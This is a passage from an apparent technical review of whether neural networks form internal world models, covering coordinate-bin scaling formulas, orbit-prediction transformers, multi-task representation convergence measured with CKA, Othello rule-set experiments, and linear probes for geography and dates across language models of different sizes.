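Each training sequence had its own size of swing *A*, speed *ω* and starting point *φ*, and contained 100 positions. The researchers cut the line into *V* bins and trained a two-layer transformer on *D* tokens in total. They tried five values of *V*, from 64 to 1,024, with five values of *D*, from 6,400 to 102,400. Every model received 20,000 updates, so a larger dataset did not also mean longer training. The results closely followed one formula:

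1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · *D*^(−1.15) · *V*^(1.33)

The left side is the share of the variation in position that the probe fails to explain. With 256 bins and 25,600 training tokens, the formula gives 1 − R² ≈ 0.007, a nearly perfect map. With 512 bins and the same data, the unexplained share grows by a factor of 2^1.33, or about 2.5, to 0.018. To restore the original quality, the data must grow by a factor *k* for which *k*^1.15 = 2^1.33. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires *k* = 2^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 2.2 times as much data, or about 57,000 tokens in this example.

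Coverage explains most of this. The same formula can be written as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · (*D*/*V*)^(−1.15) · *V*^0.18

where *D*/*V* is the average number of times each bin appears in the training data. The network can learn that two bins are neighbours only because similar positions come before and after them. Each appearance of a bin supplies a little of this evidence, and finer bins divide the same evidence among more embeddings. In the example, going from 256 to 512 bins cuts the average from 100 appearances to 50.

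If only the number of appearances per bin mattered, doubling the bins would require exactly twice the data. The extra factor of *V*^0.18 raises the requirement slightly, perhaps because a finer grid has more neighbours to put in order. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) has a similar requirement for a much simpler predictor, which sees only the current token. Its main theorem holds for typical language data only if the number of training tokens grows faster than the vocabulary. The theorem concerns prediction error, not the order of the embeddings, so it does not prove Liu and colleagues' formula.

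Two choices in the experiment make the results for small vocabularies or small datasets look somewhat better than they are. The embeddings had 32 numbers, so a probe fitted to 64 bins would reach an R² of about 0.5 even on random embeddings, compared with 0.03 for 1,024 bins. That could change 1 − R² by a factor of two, which is small beside the 40-fold change the formula gives over the same range. The researchers also recorded the best R² reached during training. With little data, the map improved at first and then got worse as the network memorised its examples, so a model trained to the end would need more data than the formula suggests.

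### Where the formula stops working

Liu and colleagues repeated the swinging-point test with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. The map improved with more data, but the gains slowed markedly at the largest datasets, and wider embeddings helped little. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more than adding data or widening the embeddings.

The formula can fail badly outside the range where it was fitted, as it does for the planetary model. For 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, it gives a 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value was 0.14, more than a million times larger. Each bin appeared about 1.4 million times on average in a single pass over the data. Bins near the edge of the grid appear less often, but even a thousandth of the average would be over 1,000 appearances. Simple lack of coverage is therefore unlikely to have caused this network's poor map.

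The two settings differ in many ways, including the number of dimensions, the number of bodies and the size of the network, and no experiment has shown which difference is responsible. One plausible cause is the training objective. Next-token prediction rewards accurate predictions, and if later layers can already make them from a disordered table, training puts little pressure on the table to become ordered. The formula is best used to describe small networks that are short of data, where coverage is the limit.

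### Removing the bins

A small vocabulary makes the predictions coarse, because each bin is wide. When Liu and colleagues trained models on elliptical orbits, the best number of bins rose with the amount of data. A network can avoid this compromise by taking the coordinates as ordinary numbers and predicting the next position directly. Nearby points then have similar inputs from the start, so the network doesn't have to learn a map.

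Vafa and colleagues had tried plain numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up. When a network generates an orbit, each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next one. Bins can remove a small error, because the prediction is rounded to one of a fixed set of positions. With plain numbers the error carries over and grows, and many generated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space.

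The remedy was to practise on imperfect input. During training, the researchers added random noise to the past positions but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network minimised

Σ |*r*ᵢ₊₁ − *f*(*r*ᵢ + *σε*ᵢ, …, *r*₀ + *σε*₀)|²

Here *r*ᵢ is the planet's position at step *i*, *f* is the network, *ε* is random noise and *σ* sets its strength. Each model received 50 positions and generated the next 50. A moderate noise strength of 0.1 gave the most accurate orbits. With the best noise level, the models using plain numbers did better than those with the best number of bins at every dataset size. Without noise, they did worse than the binned models when data were plentiful, which probably explains the earlier result.

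Using plain numbers also reduced the amount of data needed. With 100,000 training tokens, the binned models still did noticeably better on their training orbits than on new ones, a sign of memorisation. The models using plain numbers had almost no such gap.

### A window of two positions

Liu and colleagues probed a model with a context of 100 past positions and found that it represented the geometry of the ellipse rather than using Newton's method, even with smooth coordinates and stable predictions. Linear probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's two axes, and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation, with an R² of about 0.998. They recovered the gravitational force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9.

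The researchers then restricted the model to the two most recent positions. Newton's law needs no more than that when the time step Δ*t* is short:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) − Δ*t*² · *GM* · *r*(*t*)/|*r*(*t*)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the pull of a star of mass *M*. A network with a long history can fit an ellipse through many points, but training with only two positions much more strongly favors computing the pull. With the short window, R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Intermediate windows gave intermediate results.

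The force in this experiment was easier to represent than in the original one. Every orbit had the same value of *GM*, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original experiment, Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass, which a network would need at least three positions to estimate. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the represented force to test whether the network uses it, so the network may represent the force without using it.

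The short window made long-range predictions worse, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. A short window is also less suited to chess, where a piece may have stood on the same square since long before the window began, than to orbits, where two positions are enough to continue the path around a known star. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited their chess model's attention to the 50 most recent tokens, or 25 moves, the share of predicted destinations that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games, and from 97.7% to 95.8% with 200,000.

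### More data as a remedy

In the conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues say that built-in assumptions matter here and that more data or larger models are not the key. Their results support this for whether the network learns ellipses or forces. Every orbit in the training set fits both descriptions, so more orbits of the same kind give the network no basis for switching between them. The case is less clear for the map of space, because more data helped a great deal until coverage was good.

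An experiment with a much smaller world suggests the same thing. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 10 million tokens about an object that moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The data covered this world thoroughly. They then fine-tuned the networks on small datasets that gave each position a random label, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two sequences ending at the same position. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 after training on the same data, so the difference here came from the network's design.

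More training on the same data can also fail to help. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) describes worlds in which repeating an action three, four or five times always leads back to the start. Within 6,000 updates, several kinds of network learned every transition they had seen, but they still could not use the rule to fill in missing transitions after 1.5 million updates.

The closest follow-up to the planetary study changes the training signal but keeps the 7,000 bins. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about the same size on 100,000 orbits. Some versions also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Adding this target cut the mean squared error of generated positions from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² over five training runs, without any additional orbits. The improvement may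 not depend on the target being constant, because angular momentum beat a non-constant control target in only three of the five runs.

Forces remained difficult to predict. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 25 force values per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the directions are at right angles. The ordinary network averaged 0.34. The best version used positions relative to the star and an extra training signal that linked successive states of the same planet. It reached 0.54, but that result comes from a single training run.

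Fine-tuning may be part of the problem. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), which includes an analysis of the solar-system experiment, argues that it corrupts the physics a network already represents. If so, poor force predictions after fine-tuning are weak evidence that the original network lacked the information. Liu and colleagues measured an R² of 0.9 for forces in their long-window model without changing its weights, which is consistent with that concern. In a simpler setting, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, found evidence that transformers predict the motion of a weight on a spring using the matrix exponential, a standard numerical technique. They tested this by intervening on the activations.

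In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the orbit work, Liu defends the ellipse-fitting network as a valid world model, since several descriptions can predict the same motion equally well. To get a network to learn Newton's description instead, he suggests training it on more varied tasks. Fitting ellipses works for a planet around a star but fails for chaotic systems, while Newton's law covers both.

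## What does training on several tasks or rule sets change?

Liu's suggestion to train on more varied tasks is hard to test with planets or board games, because changing the task often changes the world too. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept the world the same and varied only the questions about it.

### Seven tasks about the same cities

The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Park gave every city a random number between 0 and 9,999, so the number was unrelated to the city's location. A program used the cities' coordinates to write training examples, each a short line of text with the answer at the end. For example, "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree.

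Distance was one of seven tasks. The others were the compass direction from one city to another, the area of a triangle, the angle between three cities, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside the outline of several others, and whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two more.

Park trained small six-layer transformers to predict these lines one character at a time, without ever showing them a coordinate. Each task had a million different lines. Every model trained on 42 million lines in total, so a single-task model went through its data 42 times.

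To test for a map, Park ran each city's number through the network and recorded 256 activations from the fifth layer. He fitted a linear probe on 3,250 cities and tested it on 1,250 others. For six of the seven tasks, the probe reached an R² close to 1 on a network trained on that task alone.

One task can therefore be enough for an accurate map. This makes sense geometrically, because the distances between all pairs of cities determine the layout, except that the map could be shifted, turned or mirrored. Each city also appears in questions with many others, so a single task constrains its position in many ways.

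The maps nevertheless had very different shapes. When Park plotted the directions in which the activations varied most, the cities formed thin threads in the distance network, a sheet in the angle network and separate clusters in the compass network. A linear probe does not detect such differences because it uses only the directions that contain the coordinates.

### Comparing two networks with CKA

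Park measured these differences with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. For each network, he subtracted the average city vector from every city's vector and then took the dot product of each pair of cities. This gives a table *K* with high values for cities that the network represents alike. A second network gives another table, *L*, and CKA compares the two:

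CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² · √Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating all of a network's vectors together, or scaling them equally, does not change the score.

CKA can be low even when a probe works perfectly on both networks. Suppose one network's vectors contain only a city's two coordinates, while the other's contain the same coordinates plus two unrelated features, each with twice the variance of a coordinate. A linear probe recovers the coordinates from both with an R² of 1, but their CKA is only 1/√(1 + 2²), or about 0.45.

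### More tasks made the maps more alike

Excluding the crossing task, CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48. The distance network was the least like the others. Scores also varied between networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights.

Training on two tasks made the networks much more similar. CKA exceeded 0.84 for every pair of task combinations, including combinations with no task in common. For networks that shared no tasks, it averaged about 0.85 in the later layers, whether each had trained on two tasks or three. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different starting weights scored at least 0.89, so having no tasks in common lowered similarity only slightly.

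A network trained only on the crossing task stayed near chance and formed no readable map, but networks learned the task when they were also trained on any one of the other six. Park suggests that the other task supplies coordinates that the crossing task can use. With all seven tasks, the map was visible in the directions of greatest variation, and no probe was needed to find it.

For the other six tasks, a probe could already read the map accurately after training on a single task, so the gain from adding tasks was in how similar and prominent the map was. Each added task also brought a million new lines of data. Park trained no single-task network on two million different lines, so he did not fully separate the effect of task variety from the effect of more data.

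### The argument that many tasks leave fewer options

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had given a reason to expect this result. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If *S*₁ is the set of representations good enough for one task and *S*₂ the set good enough for another, a network that does both tasks must use a representation from the overlap, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂. Each further task either shrinks the overlap or leaves it unchanged.

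This does not by itself make networks trained on different tasks form similar representations. Few representations might suit both distance and angle, and few might suit both compass and perimeter, but the two groups could still be very different from each other. For the networks to converge, training must also favour a representation that suits all four tasks. That is plausible when every task depends on the same coordinates, and Park's networks with no tasks in common are direct evidence for it. Earlier, Huh and colleagues compared 78 existing vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks had more similar representations, but these models also differed in design, objective and training data.

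Park's results do not support every part of the argument. Huh and colleagues expect more tasks to require more information about the world, but six of Park's single-task networks already contained nearly complete coordinates. Similarity in the later layers also stopped rising after two tasks. Park tested only one network design, while the hypothesis also covers networks that differ in design or in the kind of data they are trained on, such as images and text.

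Unrelated representations can have CKA scores above zero by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this chance level, and according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the rise in CKA with model size then disappears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) links the chance level to the number of directions that a representation effectively uses. Park compared about 4,500 cities using vectors with at most 256 directions, so unrelated vectors would have an average score of at most about 0.06 (256/4,500), which is too low for chance to explain a score of 0.85.

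### A theorem about yes-or-no questions

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result for a simple kind of task. A network receives *t* noisy measurements of a hidden point and must say on which side of several straight lines the point lies. If it gives the correct probability *P* for a line, then

*c* · *μ* − *b* = (*σ*/√*t*) Φ⁻¹(*P*)

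Here *μ* is the best estimate of the point, and *σ* is the size of the noise. The unit vector *c* sets the line's direction, and *b* sets its position. The left side is the distance from the estimate to the line, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If *σ*/√*t* is 0.1 and the network gives a probability of 84%, the estimate lies about 0.1 beyond the line.

On a flat map, the distances to two lines that aren't parallel fix a point. A network that answers a question about each line with correct probabilities must therefore contain the point's coordinates. In a world with *D* dimensions, fixing a point takes at least *D* questions whose lines (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) point in independent directions. With common choices for the network's final step, a linear probe can read the coordinates almost exactly.

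The proof depends on noise, because without it every correct probability is 0 or 1 and gives no information about distance. Park's tasks had no noise, and most required numerical answers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The theorem also guarantees only that the network represents the coordinates. The network may represent other things too, and these could keep its CKA with another network low.

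### Mathematical worlds with up to 16 tasks

The effect was weaker in a test with more tasks. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about integers or permutations (orderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*). A typical permutation task was to count the numbers in their original places. The researchers then used linear probes to predict properties that had not appeared in training.

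For integers, the average R² on these new properties rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with 16. For permutations, it rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then levelled off at 0.301. An untrained network scored 0.215 on permutations, so training on a single task gave no benefit. Because each input contains the whole integer or permutation, the probes test which of its properties the network makes easy to read, not whether the network has inferred a hidden world.

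Similarity between networks also rose with the number of tasks, but stayed far below Park's level. CKA between networks trained on one permutation property each averaged about 0.09 when the properties were unrelated and 0.14 when they were related. Between networks trained on four properties each, with none shared, the averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.36. One likely reason for the gap with Park is that Park's tasks all depend on the same two coordinates, while different permutation properties require quite different information. Meng and colleagues also trained their networks on only 1.28 million examples, compared with Park's 42 million.

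The total amount of training stayed fixed, so each added task left less practice for the others. Accuracy on addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with 16. The choice of tasks mattered as well as their number. A network trained on eight integer tasks needed only 20 examples to reach 72% accuracy at subtracting one from a number. When adding one was left out of the original eight tasks, accuracy fell to 17%.

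### Adding new cities to a finished map

If a network uses one map for all its tasks, learning a new city's location through one task should help with the others. Park tested this by inventing 100 cities, which he called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. He fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 lines from a single task, each including at least one Atlantis city. He mixed in some of the original data so that the network would not forget the real cities.

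Fine-tuning on angles improved the network's answers about Atlantis on all the tasks, while fine-tuning on distances improved them only for distance. The CKA scores between single-task networks partly predicted this pattern, even though the network Park fine-tuned had learned all seven tasks together. He calls a task "divergent" if a network trained on it alone has low CKA with the other single-task networks, and distance was the only divergent task.

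Park then fine-tuned on every pair of tasks, expecting each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. Pairs that included distance often did worse. He also fitted a probe to ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning tasks included distance.

A network that trained on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as the rest, so their position in the ocean was not the problem. The distance task also interfered in a network with about four times as many weights. To explain the interference, Park proposes that fine-tuning on distance stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. He did not test this by changing how similar the tasks' representations were, and one divergent task is too few to show what makes a task divergent.

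### Two sets of rules, one board

Park's tasks all describe the same world, but in *MetaOthello* the same list of moves can lead to different boards under different rules. *MetaOthello* trained Othello networks on equal numbers of games from two rule sets. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. In DelFlank, trapped discs leave the board, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

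To test whether the network kept a separate representation of the board for each game, the researchers fitted a linear "mine, yours, empty" probe to each game and compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For DelFlank, it was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after one set of directions was rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

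The network also used the boards in much the same way for both games. Editing the board with the other game's probe changed the network's predicted moves almost as effectively as using the correct probe.

The board representations still differed where the rules disagreed. The more often ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip would put different discs on a square, the less similar their directions for that square were. In the last layer, the frequency of disagreement explained 95% of the variation in similarity. A few components in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. When the researchers pushed these components towards NoMidFlip, ordinary Othello's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games fell from 0.48 to 0.01.

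When the training data rarely required tracking both boards, the network kept only the ordinary Othello board. Of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19 were still legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On longer move sequences that are legal in both games, the probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate in the fifth layer, while the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate.

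Networks trained on two rule sets predicted moves about 0.5% less well than networks trained on one, and their boards were somewhat harder to read, even though they had trained on twice as many games. Each network had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

### The same game in two vocabularies

In another *MetaOthello* experiment, the two games had the same rules, but a token that meant one square in ordinary Othello meant another in a scrambled version called Iago. The directions of the two games' probes had a similarity of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after one set was rotated to best match the other.

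That comparison needs a baseline, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even random sets of directions to a similarity of 0.68. The researchers therefore ran a harder test. They found a single rotation that turned activations from ordinary games into activations from the same games in the Iago vocabulary, then applied it to activations from new ordinary games partway through the network. When they did this at any layer except the last, the remaining layers predicted the correct Iago moves almost perfectly.

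The two boards therefore had the same internal layout, but the network may still have stored them separately. Two copies in different directions would also match after a rotation, and a similarity of 0.03 is what one would expect from such copies.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) had found a seemingly opposite result in *mOthello*. They translated random Othello games into artificial languages with different tokens for the squares and trained networks on a mixture of languages. They fitted a nonlinear probe to each network's activations for one language, then used it unchanged on another. One language in each pair used a single token per move. The table shows the percentage of squares the probe read correctly for three kinds of partner language.

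| Tokens the languages share | Partner uses one token per move | Partner uses one to three tokens per move | Partner names row and column separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 47% | 51% |
| 1 | 82% | 47% | 59% |
| 2 | 97% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

In one network trained without shared tokens, a probe fitted to one language correctly identified 96.5% of squares for that language and 53% for the other. With only four shared tokens, it correctly identified nearly the whole board.

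The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Hua and colleagues applied their probe across vocabularies without rotating it, and the unrotated similarity in *MetaOthello* was also close to zero. Both results fit a network that represents the same board for each vocabulary but in different directions. Next-token prediction does not push these directions to line up, because no game mixes vocabularies.

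Shared tokens create that link, because a token with the same meaning in both languages enters the network as the same vector. Ordinary Othello and Iago use all the same tokens, but for different squares, so their tokens provide no such link. Hua and colleagues did not test a rotation on their networks, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. They also found some alignment without shared tokens. In a network trained on 20 languages, the boards matched closely within some groups of languages but not within others.

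Hua and colleagues trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, then fine-tuned them on varied games in one language. When the two languages shared eight tokens, the network's board representations matched across them, but the fine-tuning did not improve its moves in the other language. Fine-tuning did help when the network predicted moves in a common set of output tokens, whatever the input language. Like Park's distance results, this shows that a network can use a shared representation without updating it for every task.

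### Diversity and general learning mechanisms

Other experiments vary training diversity more directly, but they study how networks recall facts and apply abstract rules. These tasks have no hidden board or map, so the results apply to world representations only by analogy.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied what happens when a model sees the same fact in different contexts. They made up 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, and ten templates that generated the surrounding text. A fact appeared in one to nine templates during training, and the researchers tested it in the rest. Each fact appeared about equally often regardless of the number of templates, so the variety of contexts changed without changing the amount of data.

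More templates slowed learning at first. After about 3,000 updates, networks trained on an intermediate number recalled facts best in new templates. By 16,000 updates, those trained on the most templates had overtaken those trained on fewer. With only one or two templates per fact, networks often never learned to recall facts in new templates, although they did so almost perfectly in familiar ones. But when facts always appeared at the same positions in the text, they were easy to find, and having few templates caused only a slight delay.

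In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether diversity leads networks to learn an abstract rule or a shortcut. The networks were given one example of an ABA or ABB pattern and had to complete a new example with different tokens. To test for a general rule, the researchers changed the activations that marked the example as ABA or ABB. They then measured the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the network gave the answer for the other pattern.

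| What varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 200 | near 0% | 200,000 | 100% |
| Tokens tied to one role (A or B) | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 10,000 tokens | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. Varying the number of examples changes the amount of data more than its diversity, and networks trained on few examples failed the task altogether. The ten-rule set also used longer patterns than the two-rule set, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of rules.

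When every token always played the same role in training, networks still reached near-perfect accuracy on test examples like those in training, but their flip rate was close to zero. They had learned which tokens went with which role. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, these networks failed when the researchers swapped the roles, but networks with a larger vocabulary still generalised.

The task did not require a transformer. A plain network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions, also reached a flip rate of 100% with 10,000 tokens, but it needed about twice as many updates as a transformer.

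## Do larger models represent the world more accurately?

The experiments on tasks and rule sets mostly compared networks of a single size. Language models trained on web text range from a few million weights to hundreds of billions, and probes usually read facts about the world more accurately from the larger ones. Some of that gain may come from the measurement, because larger models give a probe longer activation vectors, and some may come from training, because developers often train larger models on more text. Board-game models allow cleaner comparisons. Extra layers help in these models, though even small networks come close to a perfect score in Othello and chess.

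### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion weights. They gathered six lists of names with known locations or dates, each with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 entries. They ran each name through the model, stored the activations at its last token and fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. It finds the table of weights *W* that minimises

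|*Y* − *AW*|² + *λ*|*W*|²

Here *A* holds the activations, *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives R² on names the probe had not seen, using activations from 60% of the way through each model.

| What the probe predicts | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Cut in unexplained variation, 7 to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
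| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| Publication dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

Every score rises with model size. Even a nonlinear probe scored lower on world places in the smallest model (0.897) than in the largest (0.926), so the smallest model does not seem to contain an equally good map that a linear probe misses. The New York list was the hardest, probably because most of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure.

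All three Llama-2 models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the amount of text does not explain the differences between them. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. Scores again rose with size, but they were much lower than Llama-2's. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia trained on less text, 300 billion tokens. The largest Pythia model they tested is almost the same size as the smallest Llama-2, so the number of weights cannot account for the gap.

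Model size makes less difference on a second measure, the proximity error. For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark calculated the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 50%. For New York, the error fell from 33.1% in the smallest model to 26.2% in the largest, but on the world map it was 7.1% in both. R² squares errors, which gives large ones extra weight, so the largest model may mainly make fewer large errors.

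Larger models also did little better on a test of whether networks represent where places are, rather than only which country they are in. If a network stored only each place's country, a probe could still learn from its training examples where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. The average proximity error rose to 17.0% for the smallest model and 16.4% for the largest, which has ten times as many weights. Both results are far better than chance, so the networks represent more than which country each place is in.

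### World maps in models of all sizes

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) extended the test to much smaller models in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. They used 39,504 places from the same world list and put each name into the prompt "Where is X in the world?". They took the activations at the last token of the name, fitted a ridge regression on 80% of the places and measured R² on the rest.

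The models came from six families that predict the next token (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, mGPT and Llama-2) and several that learn by filling in hidden words, such as BERT and RoBERTa. R² rose with size regardless of design. Even tiny models produced a recognisable map in which the continents were roughly separated.

The score depended on more than size. BERT-Large, with 336 million weights, matched a Pythia model three times as large. Two multilingual families, XLM-R and mGPT, did worse than similar models trained mainly on English, although text in many languages probably mentions a wider range of places. We can therefore learn little about the effect of size by comparing models from different families, because their data and training methods also differ.

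The Pythia results are more useful here because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text. Their steady improvement with size is good evidence that a larger model can learn more geography from the same data. It could, for example, learn about places that the text rarely mentions.

### Larger models and geographical bias

Godey and colleagues found that larger Pythia models had a lower average squared error on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. The Gini coefficient, which they used to measure how unequal the errors were across countries and continents, rose with model size.

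These results are compatible because the Gini coefficient measures differences relative to the average. Suppose the errors for two countries fall from 4 and 6 to 1 and 2. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1, but it grows from 40% of the average error to 67%. Larger models had better maps of every continent, and the improvement was proportionally greatest where the maps were already good.

The bias probably comes from the training text. Godey and colleagues counted 15 million mentions of country names in a sample of Pythia's training text. They counted countries instead of individual places because some places, such as the Swiss town of Fully, have names that are also ordinary words. Places in frequently mentioned countries had smaller errors, although the link was weak and not statistically significant in the smallest model. A place's population had no clear relation to its error.

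Models of every size made larger errors for southern places than for northern ones, but this form of bias slowly weakened as models grew, as measured by the correlation between latitude and error.

### More inputs for the probe

Activation vectors have 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest, so the probe for the largest has twice as many inputs. The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues showed that extra width can raise a probe's score even without training.

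Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each activation vector to a copy of itself, which doubles the number of inputs without adding information. The scores got slightly worse. But copying the vector can't reproduce the effect of widening the network, because a wider network also supplies new combinations of its input. With two copies, the prediction is *AW*₁ + *AW*₂, which equals *A*(*W*₁ + *W*₂), so the probe can make exactly the same predictions as before. The penalty is smallest when the two tables are equal, and it is then half the original penalty, so copying the vector has the same effect as halving *λ*.

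For place names, those combinations could capture more of the spelling, which alone partly indicates where a place is. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) provides a baseline for such scores by fitting probes to word vectors of 300 numbers learned from Wikipedia. Each name has one fixed vector, so comparing a language model with this baseline shows how much the model's layers add to simple associations between words.

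Before fitting some of their probes, Gurnee and Tegmark compressed the activations by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most. They did this to limit memorisation by the probe. Keeping the same number of directions for every model would also make comparisons between sizes fairer, because all the probes would have the same number of inputs. However, information about places could lie outside the directions kept for one model and inside those kept for another.

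### How many labels the probe gets

The apparent benefit of model size also depends on how many examples are used to fit the probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested this by training probes on between 32 and a million labelled statements. The probes were trained to distinguish short true statements from copies with a false answer, such as the wrong branch of the armed forces for a soldier.

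Wu and Wei scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false statement in the wrong order. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. Probes on smaller models also needed far more labels. To get halfway from 0.5 to its lowest error, the probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels, and the probe on the largest needed 240.

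Two formulas summarise the Qwen2.5 results. For a model with *N* billion weights, the lowest error the probe can reach is

*E* ≈ 0.15 · *N*^(−0.22)

With *D* labels, the expected error is

*E* + (0.5 − *E*) · 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

With 1,000 labels, the second formula gives 0.44 for the smallest model and 0.18 for the largest, a difference of 0.26. With a million labels, the measured difference is only 0.12. A study with few labels can therefore make a small model appear to represent almost nothing about the world when the probe has had too few examples. The formula's typical error is 0.03.

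Larger models still have an advantage when there are more labels. Random features of a wide network are unlikely to explain this advantage, because the wording of a statement gives few clues to whether it is true. The benefit varied between model families. Doubling the number of weights cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5, 14% in Qwen2.5 and 7% in Ministral-3.

### Newer open-weight models

The broadest recent measurement of world maps found no improvement with model size. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) fitted linear probes to 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion weights. The probes recovered latitude and longitude from every model, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68. Averaged over both coordinates, R² was 0.59 for models with up to 4 billion weights, 0.55 for those with 8 to 14 billion and 0.57 for those with 24 billion or more.

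This is a weak test of the effect of model size, because it used only 45 cities. Each probe was fitted on just 36 of them, which is too few to find a precise direction among thousands of activations. Many of the cities are probably also famous enough for the smallest models to have learned where they are. The Llama-2 models had scored much higher with tens of thousands of places, so the small sample is a more likely cause of the flat result than a limit on what large models represent.

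*GPSBench* (2026) instead tests whether models can name the place at a given pair of coordinates. Across four Qwen3 models with 8 billion to 235 billion weights, the share of countries identified correctly rose from 59.4% to 86.5%, that of provinces from 26.4% to 52.5%, and that of cities only from 1.0% to 2.8%. A probe's R² on a world map is a poor measure of this fine detail, because a probe could score high by placing every city near the middle of its country.

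Wu and colleagues also found that causal interventions can create a false trend with model size. They added a direction for a concept such as Paris to a model's activations and measured how much more probable related words became. When they used the same strength in every model, the effect seemed to grow steadily across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. But the activations differed in length between models, so the added vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the original.

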